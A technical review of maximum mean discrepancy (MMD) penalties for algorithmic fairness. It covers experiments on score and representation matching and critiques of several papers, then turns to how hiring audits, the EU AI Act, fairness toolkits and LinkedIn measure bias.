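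The student result calls for caution because the test set contains only 99 of the 395 students. If boys and girls are about equally numerous, chance alone would produce an average Kolmogorov distance of about 0.16 between groups with identical score distributions, so the curve gives little information about models fairer than that. On Adult, with 12,661 people in the test set, the corresponding figure is below 0.02.

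Rychener and colleagues repeated the classification experiments with equal opportunity as the criterion and found the same pattern. The energy distance did much better than Cho and colleagues' method on Adult (0.841 against 0.765) and slightly worse than the Sinkhorn divergence on Compas (0.660 against 0.666).

### Matching logits within each outcome

*Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (Chung, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) applied a Gaussian MMD to the logits of image classifiers. The goal was equalized odds, so the method computes one penalty for images with the attribute being predicted and another for images without it. Both penalties use the plug-in estimate. With several protected groups, the method adds up the penalties for every pair of groups.

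The classifier was ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the main data set was CelebA, with more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Each cell in this table gives the equalized-odds gap, which combines the differences in true and false positive rates, followed by accuracy, both in percent. FSCL+ is the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

| Predicted attribute, protected attribute | No penalty | FSCL+ | MMD on logits |
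|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, sex | 23.7, 82.6 | 6.5, 79.1 | 2.5, 80.8 |
| Attractive, age | 20.7, 79.9 | 12.4, 79.1 | 11.2, 79.1 |
| Big nose, sex | 21.4, 84.7 | 4.7, 82.9 | 0.5, 82.4 |
| Bags under eyes, sex | 16.8, 84.3 | 3.0, 83.4 | 2.7, 83.9 |

Across seven such tasks, the MMD penalty reduced the gap by an average of 41 percent compared with FSCL+. The paper also reports an average accuracy gain of 3.9 percent, but its results imply a gain of about one percentage point.

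One of the rival methods treats the logits in each group as normally distributed, so it can match only their means and variances. For attractiveness and sex, it left a gap of 18.6, compared with 2.5 for MMD. Chung and colleagues also trained a small network to reproduce a distribution with several peaks, which worked with the MMD penalty but not with the normal approximation.

These comparisons are weaker than those by Rychener and colleagues because they show one result per method, not a curve. Chung and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.1, depending on the experiment. A rival method with a stronger penalty might have reached the same gap at the same accuracy. The tables also omit the spread over repeated runs, which matters most for UTK Face, a smaller set of about 20,000 faces. When gender is the protected attribute in that dataset, the gap is 3.2 for the MMD penalty and 3.5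 for FSCL+, and the MMD penalty's accuracy is two points lower. The test set has 100 images for each combination of gender and age class, so a single image changes an error rate by one percentage point.

A small equalized-odds gap also leaves demographic parity unsatisfied when outcome rates differ between groups. In the CelebA test images, annotators recorded a big nose for 11 percent of the women and 38 percent of the men. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60 percent of the big noses in each group and wrongly labels 10 percent of the other faces. It satisfies equalized odds but assigns the label to 15 percent of women and 29 percent of men.

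### When the penalty acts on the wrong score

Bakker and colleagues' reproduction of FairCLIP is the clearest failure in this literature. The model rates how well a text matches an eye scan, and the data are 10,000 scans with clinical notes. For each group, the penalty compares the distribution of similarities between scans and their own notes with the distribution in the whole batch. It originally used the Sinkhorn distance.

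With race as the protected attribute, that penalty reduced the Sinkhorn distance between Black patients and the population from about 12,000 after ordinary fine-tuning to 31, and the distance for Asian patients from about 4,800 to 29. But the decisions didn't become fairer. The gap between racial groups in the rate of glaucoma predictions was 8.8 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.8 with the penalty, with standard deviations of about 6 points over three runs. The area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the model separates patients with and without glaucoma, fell from 70 to 66 percent.

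A likely reason is that the penalty and the diagnosis use different scores. The penalty uses the similarities between scans and notes, but the model makes a diagnosis by choosing which of two fixed phrases, one for a photo of glaucoma and one for a photo of non-glaucoma, is closer to the scan. Two groups can have identical similarities between scans and notes and still differ in which phrase their scans resemble. The official code weakens the connection further because it calculates the similarities differently from the published formula and rescales each group's values before comparing them. Bakker and colleagues corrected both problems, but a smaller distance was still not associated with fairer predictions.

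The Gaussian and Laplacian MMD versions failed differently, in that the distances themselves hardly changed. Bakker and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.0000001 to 1,000, so a weak penalty is not an obvious explanation. The kernel may have been too wide for the scores, leaving the penalty with little effect on them. Noise may also have hidden small real differences. With two samples of 32 and an average similarity of 0.5, the plug-in MMD is about 0.18 even at parity.

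Bakker and colleagues didn't test an MMD penalty on the scores that produce the decisions, so these results aren't strong evidence against one. They are a reason to check, after training, whether the distance has fallen on new data and whether the selection rates have changed with it.

### Other penalties and language models

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports that a penalty on the angle between the groups' average feature vectors outperforms MMD and other penalties on four tabular data sets and one image data set. But that penalty acts on predicted probabilities, while the MMD penalty it is compared with acts on a hidden layer, so the advantage may come from where the penalty acts rather than from the choice of distance. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) also applies its MMD penalty to a hidden layer, with a weight of 10.

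The theoretical argument for the new penalty is also weak. The paper claims that the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence gives tighter control because, for normal distributions, it is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of difference. But this inequality guarantees only that the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is small when the Kullback–Leibler divergence is small, and a developer who minimises the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence would need the converse.

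For language models, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes the same kind of objective, which adds a prediction loss to $\lambda$ times a distance, such as MMD, between the groups' predicted class probabilities. It uses 17 values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 10. The method can handle overlapping groups, such as women and older people.

The paper is about closed models. Outside developers can't change these models' weights, so they can't add a penalty to the language model's training, but they can train a smaller classifier on its outputs and apply the penalty to that classifier. With more than two classes, each person's output is a list of probabilities, so the fast calculation that sorts single scores doesn't apply. The penalty also covers only the classification. If the language model writes a reference letter, someone has to turn the text into numbers before any kernel can compare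 the groups.

### Does the improvement carry over to new people?

A flexible model can match the groups in its training data without matching them in general. Rychener and colleagues prove a bound on the difference for models with yes-or-no outputs. With at least 95 percent probability, the true gap in selection rates exceeds the gap in the training data by no more than $\tfrac12\sqrt{\mathcal E(m)} + \tfrac12\sqrt{\mathcal E(n)}$, where $m$ and $n$ are the group sizes and

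$$\mathcal E(N) = \frac{4}{N}\Big( V\big(\ln(2N/V) + 1\big) + 5.5 \Big).$$

$V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different decision rules a type of model can represent. For a linear classifier with 14 features, it is 15. With groups of 10,000 and 20,000 people, the bound then allows the true gap to be 0.20 larger than the training gap. For neural networks, $V$ is usually far larger and the bound is useless, so the true gap has to be estimated from held-out data.

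Rychener and colleagues' results on held-out data are the most relevant to demographic parity. Their penalty averages squared gaps over thresholds, while they judged the models by the largest gap, which in principle can be large even when the average is small. The favourable trade-offs between accuracy and fairness suggest that this seldom happens with ordinary models trained this way. But the trade-offs are summarised by the area under a curve, which combines accuracy with fairness and so doesn't show how large a threshold gap remains at a given MMD.

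The curves also somewhat overstate what a developer can achieve, because they show test results for every $\lambda$, while a developer has to pick one value before seeing the test data. Rychener and colleagues found that performance can be highly sensitive to this choice. The safest procedure is to choose $\lambda$ on a separate validation set, using the selection rates at the thresholds the lender or employer expects to use, and to keep the test set for one final check.

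The experiments also cover a narrow range of data. Han et al., Prost et al. and Rychener et al. all rely partly on Adult, whose records are more than thirty years old. The strongest result for the energy distance and the main comparison between MMD and correlation both come from Adult. The Compas results show that the advantage can disappear on other data.

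## Experiments that match internal representations

A fairness penalty on a model's scores constrains only those scores. If a bank trains a repayment model with such a penalty and another team reuses most of the network to predict which customers will accept an offer, the new scores can still differ widely between groups. The alternative is to apply MMD to a hidden layer, a list of numbers that the network computes between input and output and that serves as an internal representation of each person. The part of the network that turns this representation into a score is called the head.

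### Exact parity carries over to every output

Let $h(X)$ be the representation of a random person, and suppose it has the same distribution in both groups. Then for every set $C$ of possible representations,

$$P(h(X) \in C \mid A) = P(h(X) \in C \mid B).$$

If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, so does the output of any head $g$. For any set $D$ of outputs, the output falls in $D$ exactly when the representation falls in the set that $g$ maps into $D$, and that set has the same probability in both groups. *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning* (Oneto, Donini and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to justify matching representations instead of scores. The argument holds for any threshold or price, and for a head that someone trains later without considering fairness.

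However, the argument holds only if the head receives nothing except the representation. If the second team also feeds in postcodes, parity can fail. The argument also applies only to the population in which the distributions match, so a bank that expands into a new region has to check again that they match.

Exact independence also makes some errors unavoidable when the groups' outcome rates differ. A group's error rate is at least the difference between the share of its members who have the outcome and the share for whom the model predicts it. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference in outcome rates minus the threshold gap, a result that Shkabrii and colleagues take from Zhao and Gordon. If 70 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B repay, the two groups' error rates under any rule that satisfies parity sum to at least 0.2. A penalty on scores causes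 this problem for one task, while an independent representation causes it for every task with unequal outcome rates, including tasks for which parity was never a goal.

### A small distance gives a weaker guarantee

Suppose the representation is a single number, 0.499 for everyone in group A and 0.501 for everyone in group B. The Gaussian MMD with $\sigma = 0.1$ is only 0.02. But the head $1/(1+e^{-4000(z-0.5)})$ turns these values into scores of 0.018 and 0.982. Ordinary training can produce such a head if the small difference helps predict the outcome.

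Because MMD is defined as a maximum over functions, the gap in a head's mean scores is at most $\lVert g \rVert$ times the MMD, where $\lVert g \rVert$ is the head's size in the kernel's function class. A small MMD therefore guarantees a small gap only if the head's size is also limited. The head above has a slope of 1,000 at its centre, so its size is at least 100. With an MMD of 0.02, the bound is at least 2, which doesn't exclude any possible gap.

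Oneto and colleagues extend this bound from mean scores to the MMD between the outputs of a linear head with weights $v$. The output MMD is at most some factor times the MMD between the representations. With linear kernels on both, the factor is the length of $v$, so limiting the weights is enough to control it. With a Gaussian kernel on a representation of two or more dimensions, the factor is infinite whatever the weights, because the head's output doesn't change when the representation moves perpendicular to $v$, and the only function in the Gaussian kernel's class that is constant along a direction is zero. If the representation stays within a bounded range, the gap in mean output for a given continuous head still goes to zero as the MMD does, but no fixed multiple of the MMD bounds the gap.

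### A bound for linear heads

Shkabrii and colleagues, whose FairSplit method lets the classifier use only part of the representation, prove a bound that a developer can calculate. It assumes a linear head with $K$ outputs, $d$ dimensions in the part that the classifier uses, and no weight larger than $B$ in absolute value. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between two groups' mean logits. Then

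$$\Delta \le c\,B\sqrt{Kd}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}},$$

where HSIC uses linear kernels and $c$ depends on the group sizes. With two groups, the group sizes cancel, and the bound becomes

$$\Delta \le B\sqrt{Kd}\;\lVert \nu_A - \nu_B \rVert,$$

where $\nu_A$ and $\nu_B$ are the groups' mean representations. The last factor is the MMD with a linear kernel. The bound holds because a matrix of $Kd$ weights, none larger than $B$, can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most $B\sqrt{Kd}$. With one output, 100 dimensions and weights of at most 0.1, this factor is 1, so the gap in mean logits cannot exceed the distance between the mean representations.

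On trained models, the bound was 2.0 times the actual gap in mean logits on Adult and 2.4 times on CelebA. On Compas it was 14.3 times the gap, because that experiment had four groups, the smallest with 5 percent of the people. The size of the representation alone made little difference, although the formula suggests that smaller representations are fairer. Ordinary networks on Adult with 32 to 512 dimensions all had threshold gaps between 17.5 and 19.8 percentage points.

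Equal mean logits, like equal mean scores, do not imply equal selection rates. The bound also doesn't cover nonlinear heads, and Shkabrii and colleagues tested how much information about gender such heads could recover. They froze each trained model and fitted new classifiers, called probes, to predict gender from the part of the representation reserved for prediction. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for men and women, of 50 percent.

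For the CelebA model that predicts attractiveness, a linear probe identified gender with 88.2 percent balanced accuracy, slightly more than the 85.7 percent on the ordinary network's representation. A small neural network reached 94.5 percent. FairSplit cut that model's threshold gap by about two thirds, but another developer could still build a very unfair head on the same representation.

FairSplit worked better when the representation was reused for an ordinary task. In one experiment, the researchers trained a representation to predict high cheekbones from photographs, then fitted a new linear head to predict whether the person was young, without using gender labels. With features from CLIP, a model that links images and text, the threshold gap was 9.1 points with FairSplit and 21.4 without it. Average precision, a measure of how well the scores rank positive cases, fell from 96.5 to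 93.1 percent. A nonlinear probe could still identify gender from the representation with 97.2 percent balanced accuracy. A new head trained for an ordinary purpose can therefore be fairer even when the representation is far from independent of gender, though the carry-over argument doesn't guarantee this.

### Matching across many tasks

Oneto and colleagues designed their method for reuse. A single shared layer feeds a separate linear head for each task, and training minimises the average prediction loss plus a penalty on the distance between men's and women's representations in each task. They compared the distance between average representations, the unbiased estimate of MMD with a Gaussian kernel, and the Sinkhorn divergence.

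The tasks came from three data sets. One has exam scores from 139 London schools, with each school as a task. Another has first-semester grades in ten exams at the University of Genoa, and the third has film ratings by 943 MovieLens users. To test whether the shared layer could be reused on a new task, the researchers trained it on all tasks but one and froze it. They then fitted a new head on 70 percent of the remaining task's data and tested it on the other 30 percent.

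The table gives the error rate in percent, followed by the gender gap in percentage points. The gap is the absolute difference between the shares of men and women who receive a given output, averaged over all possible outputs. These results are for new tasks, with a nonlinear shared layer and without gender as an input.

| Training | Schools | University | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.7, 8.8 | 9.1, 17.5 | 7.9, 12.8 |
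| Average | 9.9, 1.8 | 11.7, 13.6 | 10.3, 1.2 |
| Gaussian MMD | 10.1, 1.7 | 11.9, 12.6 | 10.1, 0.9 |
| Sinkhorn | 10.2, 1.7 | 11.6, 11.5 | 9.8, 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 13.4, 3.2 | 11.0, 10.1 | 11.5, 2.2 |

Matching averages worked almost as well as MMD, probably because every head was linear. With linear heads, equal average representations already gave men and women equal average outputs before rounding to a class or grade. Oneto and colleagues conclude that all three of their penalties beat earlier methods, but on the university data, an adversarial method by Edwards and Storkey had both a lower error rate and a smaller gap.

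The university results also show how much the shared layer matters. With a linear layer, MMD reduced the gap on a new exam to 1.1 points, at an error rate of 16.5 percent. The nonlinear layer was more accurate but left a gap of 12.6 points.

Gaps were larger on new tasks than on training tasks. For MMD with the nonlinear layer, they rose from 0.7 to 1.7 points for schools, from 7.2 to 12.6 for the university and from 0.2 to 0.9 for MovieLens. The paper proves that, with high probability, the average squared MMD on future tasks exceeds the average on the training tasks by at most a term proportional to $\sqrt{r/T}$, plus a smaller term, where $r$ is the number of dimensions in the representation and $T$ is the number of training tasks. The proof assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. The bound is most useful when there are many more training tasks than dimensions,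 but the university data provide only nine training tasks once one exam is held out. The bound also covers only the average over future tasks, so any single task may have a much larger gap.

### Minimising the power of a test

Instead of penalising the distance itself, Deka and Sutherland penalise the estimated power of an MMD test to tell the protected groups apart. Their method, MMD-B-Fair, minimises

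$$\lambda_s\,\rho_{\text{group}} - \lambda_t\,\rho_{\text{target}} + \lambda_{\text{cls}}\,L,$$

where $\rho_{\text{group}}$ is that power, $\rho_{\text{target}}$ is the power to tell the outcome classes apart, and $L$ is the prediction loss. The power estimates use the formula for a block test, whose critical value needs no permutations. When the researchers used critical values from permutations instead, training could rarely push the power for the protected groups below about one half.

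Power lies between 0 and 1, so the two tests are on the same scale. In an experiment on the Adult dataset, replacing the power with the MMD divided by its standard deviation gave representations that were perfectly fair but useless for predicting income. A smaller penalty weight might have prevented this, since other researchers have trained useful models with a plain MMD penalty. Low power doesn't guarantee parity, because a test with more people might still find a difference.

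The experiments used three datasets: Adult, with sex as the protected attribute; Compas, with race; and Heritage Health, with age at the first claim. Heritage Health contains insurance records for more than 60,000 patients, and the task was to predict an index of mortality risk. One version of the method aims for demographic parity and another for equalized odds.

The equalized-odds version gave the best combination of accuracy and parity on Adult. But income was statistically independent of sex in that experiment's test set, although the two were strongly related in the training data. A perfect classifier would therefore have satisfied parity on the test set, so the result gives little evidence of how much accuracy a classifier loses by satisfying parity when outcome rates differ between groups.

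It is difficult to show that a representation hides group membership. In *Fair Representation Learning with Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distance Constraint*, Lopotenco, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied an MMD constraint to two-dimensional maps of 1,000 census records and judged by eye that men and women had become mixed. Deka and Sutherland instead trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from the representation. With enough regularisation, the classifiers did no better than always guessing the larger group, which is right 76 percent of the time on Heritage Health. On representations from two of the four rival methods, the classifiers were right every time. An MMD test with a learned kernel was far more sensitive than the classifiers, even with 64 samples at a time.

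Shkabrii and colleagues later reran the parity version on Adult, choosing among settings that kept at least 95 percent of the ordinary model's average precision. At the chosen setting, the threshold gap fell from 19.4 to 3.7 points, but the method did not hide gender in the representation. A nonlinear probe identified gender with 79.3 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 79.1 percent for the ordinary model.

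To test transfer, Deka and Sutherland took representations trained for the mortality index and fitted ordinary classifiers for five medical conditions. Averaged over the five, the results in percent and percentage points were:

| Representation | Accuracy | Threshold gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|
| FCRL, which limits mutual information | 60.1 | 1.5 |
| sIPM, which uses another integral probability metric | 71.5 | 28.7 |
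| MMD-B-Fair, parity version | 69.9 | 21.0 |
| MMD-B-Fair, equalized-odds version | 69.5 | 11.0 |

The equalized-odds version offers the best compromise, but neither version made parity carry over reliably. In one condition, the parity version left a gap of 34 points. A gap this large can occur even when no classifier predicts age more accurately than always guessing the larger group, which is right 76 percent of the time. If a new head selects 30 percent of the larger age group and 64 percent of the smaller one, guessing age from its decisions is right only about 69 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy would reveal the leak, since it would be 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for the majority guess.

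### MMD against penalties on predictions

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* compares an MMD penalty on a hidden layer with four penalties on predictions. The results for Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, are averages over ten runs. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates.

| Penalty | Accuracy, percent | Threshold gap, points | Equal-opportunity gap, points |
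|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference in means | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD on the hidden layer | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

MMD removed most of the threshold gap, but the simple penalty on means left a smaller gap and gave higher accuracy. Matching the hidden layer therefore has no benefit here for a developer who needs parity for a single output. The equal-opportunity gap roughly doubled with MMD and also rose with three of the four other penalties. Because more men than women in the data have high incomes, a model that equalises selection rates can easily select a larger share of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men.

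On Compas with gender, MMD reduced the threshold gap from 13.2 to 3.1 points, and the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty reduced it to 1.3. (The paper's text puts the MMD figure above 14, but its table gives 3.09.)

The paper attributes the success of its penalty partly to a "tighter" bound, which relies on the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence being no larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence for normal distributions. The proof uses half of the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence that the paper defines, and the inequality can fail with the full definition. If one group's scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the other's have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is 7.4 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first group to the second is 4.8. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence can also be larger than MMD. For pair B and a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma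 = 0.1$, it is 9.1, while squared MMD is 1.06.

A smaller penalty value is not a stronger guarantee, since dividing any penalty by ten makes it smaller without changing the disparity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does limit the remaining disparity, because no threshold gap can exceed the square root of half the divergence. A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits every gap to 0.1.

The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence has no such limit. Suppose half of each group has scores spread evenly over the same interval of width 0.001 near 0.2. The other half is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 in group A, and between 0.6 and 0.8 in group B. The divergence between the two densities is only 0.01, because the shared peak dominates it, yet at a threshold of 0.6 the model selects half of group B and nobody from group A. The experimental results may still favour the new penalty, but the claimed tightness does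 not explain them.

### Removing group differences by projection

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) removes differences between groups directly, whereas a penalty reduces the distance between them gradually during training. The method first turns each representation into a few hundred random cosine features, whose inner products approximate a Gaussian kernel. It then averages these features within each group to get prototypes, which are approximate mean embeddings. Finally, it projects everyone's features onto the directions in which the prototypes do not differ. With two groups, the basic version removes a single direction. Estimating the prototypes requires group labels, but applying the finished projection does not.

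If the prototypes are exact, the cleaned features have the same mean in every group, so their MMD with a linear kernel is zero. Any linear head on these features then gives the groups equal mean outputs. A nonlinear head may not, because the features can still differ in spread or shape. Higher-order versions also match covariances and some further moments. The paper proves full independence only if the matched averages determine the whole distribution of the cleaned features, which is not guaranteed.

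Mogharabin and colleagues measured what remained on Moji, a set of tweets in African-American and Standard American English. The protected attribute is dialect, and all values except the last column are relative to the features before projection:

| Highest order matched | Dependence on dialect (HSIC) | Gap in means | Gap in covariances | Relative change to the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
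| 1 | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.687 | 0.679 | 0.279 | 0.362 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.563 | 0.124 | 0.540 |

The first-order version should make the gap in means zero, but the measured gap hardly changed. Errors in the estimated prototypes or the scaling of the gap may explain this. Matching up to the third order removed more than half of the measured dependence, but it changed the features greatly and still left the representation far from independent of dialect.

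The main results for outputs concern error rates and the worst-served group. When a classifier predicted the sentiment of the tweets, the gap in true positive rates between dialects, measured in whichever of the two classes had the larger gap, fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points, while accuracy fell from 80.1 to 79.2 percent. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the paper reports an average of four gaps, only one of which compares selection rates. For race, that average fell from 23.2 to 15.4 points with almost no change in accuracy, but readers can't tell from the average how much the gap in selection rates fell.

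## What audits and deployed systems measure

The audit rules and company measurements described below use selection rates, error rates and measures of ranking quality. None of them uses MMD, which has reached practitioners mainly as a training penalty, through a Google software library.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) specifies the calculations in a rule that took effect in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), they depend on what the tool produces:

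- If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the selection rate of each category of people.
- If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the full sample and calculates each category's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above that median.

In both cases, the auditor divides each category's rate by the highest category's rate to get the "impact ratio", which for two categories is the disparate impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer then publishes the rates, the ratios and the number of people in each category. The rule sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 can satisfy the audit requirement, although using it might still break other discrimination laws.

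Few such audits are public. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers their tools, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. The paper calls the audits "disparate impact audits" because they measure only this kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

DCWP requires these calculations "at a minimum", so an auditor could add an MMD. Readers could not calculate one from the published results, because a single scoring rate for each category doesn't reveal the distribution of scores.

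The impact ratio for a small category can vary widely by chance. In one of the rule's own examples, with 2,571 applicants, the tool selects 52.2 percent of White men and 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2 percent), for an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Even if the tool's true selection rate for Native American women were 50 percent, it would have a 31 percent chance of selecting seven or fewer out of 17. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but must then explain the omission and still report the category's size and rate.

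In the other example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Two categories share the highest scoring rate, 75 percent, and one of them contains only four people. They make up 2.4 percent of applicants, too large a share to exclude. The table has two four-person categories, and if scores were unrelated to category, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them reached 75 percent. Any category with an ordinary scoring rate of 50 percent would then have an impact ratio of 0.67 or less. Dividing by the highest of fourteen rates therefore tends to produce low ratios by chance.

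### The above-median test

DCWP's first draft compared average scores, as National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* describes. A ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If two groups average 0.4 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.80. On a scale from 300 to 850, the same averages become 520 and 575, and the ratio rises to 0.90. The above-median test avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on the rule's score calculations, concludes that the ratio of averages consistently detects too little bias.

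But the test uses only one threshold. In pair B (0.1 and 0.9 in one group, 0.4 and 0.6 in the other), the median of the full sample is 0.5, whatever the relative sizes of the groups. Half of each group scores above it, so both impact ratios are 1.00, the best possible result. Yet if 100 people from each group apply and the employer interviews the 50 with the highest scores, all 50 come from the first group.

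Smooth distributions can cause the same problem. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in one group and 0.15 in the other:

| Threshold | Selection rate, narrower group | Selection rate, wider group | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the median) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 15.9% | 25.2% | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 0.25 |

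*Local Law 144* makes the same objection to relying on a single threshold. It proposes two measures, AucDI and PfDI, that combine results from every threshold, and suggests refining AucDI with a prior. A prior over thresholds would play the same role as the weights in the weighted-threshold kernel.

These measures use ratios, whereas MMD uses differences, and the two can give very different impressions. For the normal distributions above, the MMD with the uniform-weight kernel is 0.053, a root mean square gap of about five percentage points. An auditor could easily dismiss that, even though one group's selection rate is four times the other's at a threshold of 0.7. Putting more weight on high thresholds helps only a little. Spreading all the weight evenly between 0.65 and 0.75 raises the MMD to 0.07. Gaps between small rates are always small, so an employer that selects very few applicants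 needs the ratio as well.

Ties also cause difficulty because the rule counts only scores above the median. In pair A, everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51. If the higher-scoring group makes up 60 percent of applicants, the median is 0.51 and nobody scores above it, so both scoring rates are zero and the impact ratio is undefined. If the lower-scoring group makes up 60 percent, the median is 0.49 and the ratio is zero. A tool that rates people from one to five stars can have the same problem.

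### The four-fifths guideline in late 2026

The legal standing of the four-fifths benchmark weakened sharply in 2026. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the benchmark's source, adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. In its announcement, the department objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and that this pressured them to discriminate by race.

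Other agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines' interpretive rules. The commission projected in its agenda that final action would come in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree. Law360 reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review.

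Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal disparate impact law, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face liability. Some state laws may also require employers to keep collecting data on race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. Employers therefore still have reason to calculate selection rates, even though federal agencies are less likely to ask for them.

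New York's rule is city law and doesn't depend on the federal guidelines, although DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with them. However, its categories rely on the EEO-1 report, a federal form on which employers state the race and sex of their workforce. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending this reporting and took comments until August 24. If the reporting ends, the city may have to define the categories itself.

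None of this makes MMD more likely to become a legal standard, because the federal government now objects to liability based on statistical disparities alone, however an auditor measures them.

### What the EU AI Act leaves open

The EU AI Act classes many hiring and credit-scoring tools as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. Their technical documentation must also include the metrics they use to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The Act does not prescribe a fairness metric or a minimum ratio, so a provider could choose MMD, a threshold gap or another metric.

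The Act also includes a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, give the example of someone denied a bank loan. Neither MMD nor a selection rate can provide such an explanation, because both describe groups rather than the reasons for a particular decision.

### Audit toolkits

Two widely used open-source toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), also measure demographic parity by comparing selection rates. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, reports the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, or the lowest divided by the highest. AIF360, which IBM developed, subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so a negative number means the unprivileged group is at a disadvantage. It also offers the corresponding ratio.

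Fairlearn's general tool for comparing groups calculates a statistic within each group and then compares the results. This design works for the uniform-weight MMD, which requires only each group's selection rates at many thresholds, but not for a Gaussian MMD, which requires similarities between members of different groups.

### MinDiff, an MMD penalty in a public library

MinDiff, part of Google's TensorFlow Model Remediation library, adds a penalty during training when a model's outputs differ between two sets of examples. MMD is one of the penalties it offers. By default, the penalty has a weight of 1 and the kernel is Gaussian with a length scale of 0.1. A Laplacian kernel is also available. For classifiers, the documentation suggests converting raw outputs (logits) to probabilities before applying the kernel. This matters because 0.1 is a moderate distance between two probabilities but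 a very small one between two logits.

MinDiff's main purpose is to equalise error rates, but the developer chooses which examples its penalty compares. To equalise false positive rates, for instance, the developer supplies only examples whose true label is negative, as Prost and colleagues did in their experiments on census data. If the developer supplied examples from both groups regardless of label, the penalty would target demographic parity instead.

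The public evidence for MinDiff comes mainly from experiments of this kind, not from before-and-after figures for a Google product. In its tutorials, Google also evaluates the trained models by error rates at chosen thresholds, not by their MMD. MinDiff shows that MMD is practical enough for a standard library, but there is little public evidence of how much fairer the penalty makes deployed systems.

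### How LinkedIn measures fairness

LinkedIn offers a detailed view of measurement in a working product. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe how the company compares its AI systems' performance across racial and ethnic groups. They name three measures in use:

- The first compares how often the system wrongly flags members of each group. The paper calls this the false positive rate, but its formula divides by everyone in the group, not just by those with a negative outcome.
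- The second looks at neighbours in a ranked list. If people from one group repeatedly turn out to be more relevant than the people from another group ranked just above them, the system is ranking them too low.
- The third compares the quality of the rankings that members of each group see when they use the site.

All three use actual outcomes, such as how relevant a recommendation turned out to be, so none of them measures demographic parity. A system could rank one group far below another and still pass if the outcomes justified the order.

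The paper reports results for two systems, both of which LinkedIn counts as low bias. In the system that ranks members, the neighbour test found no significant under-ranking of Black, Hispanic and Native American members in the top six positions. In the system that recommends items, the confidence intervals for ranking quality overlapped across all six racial and ethnic groups.

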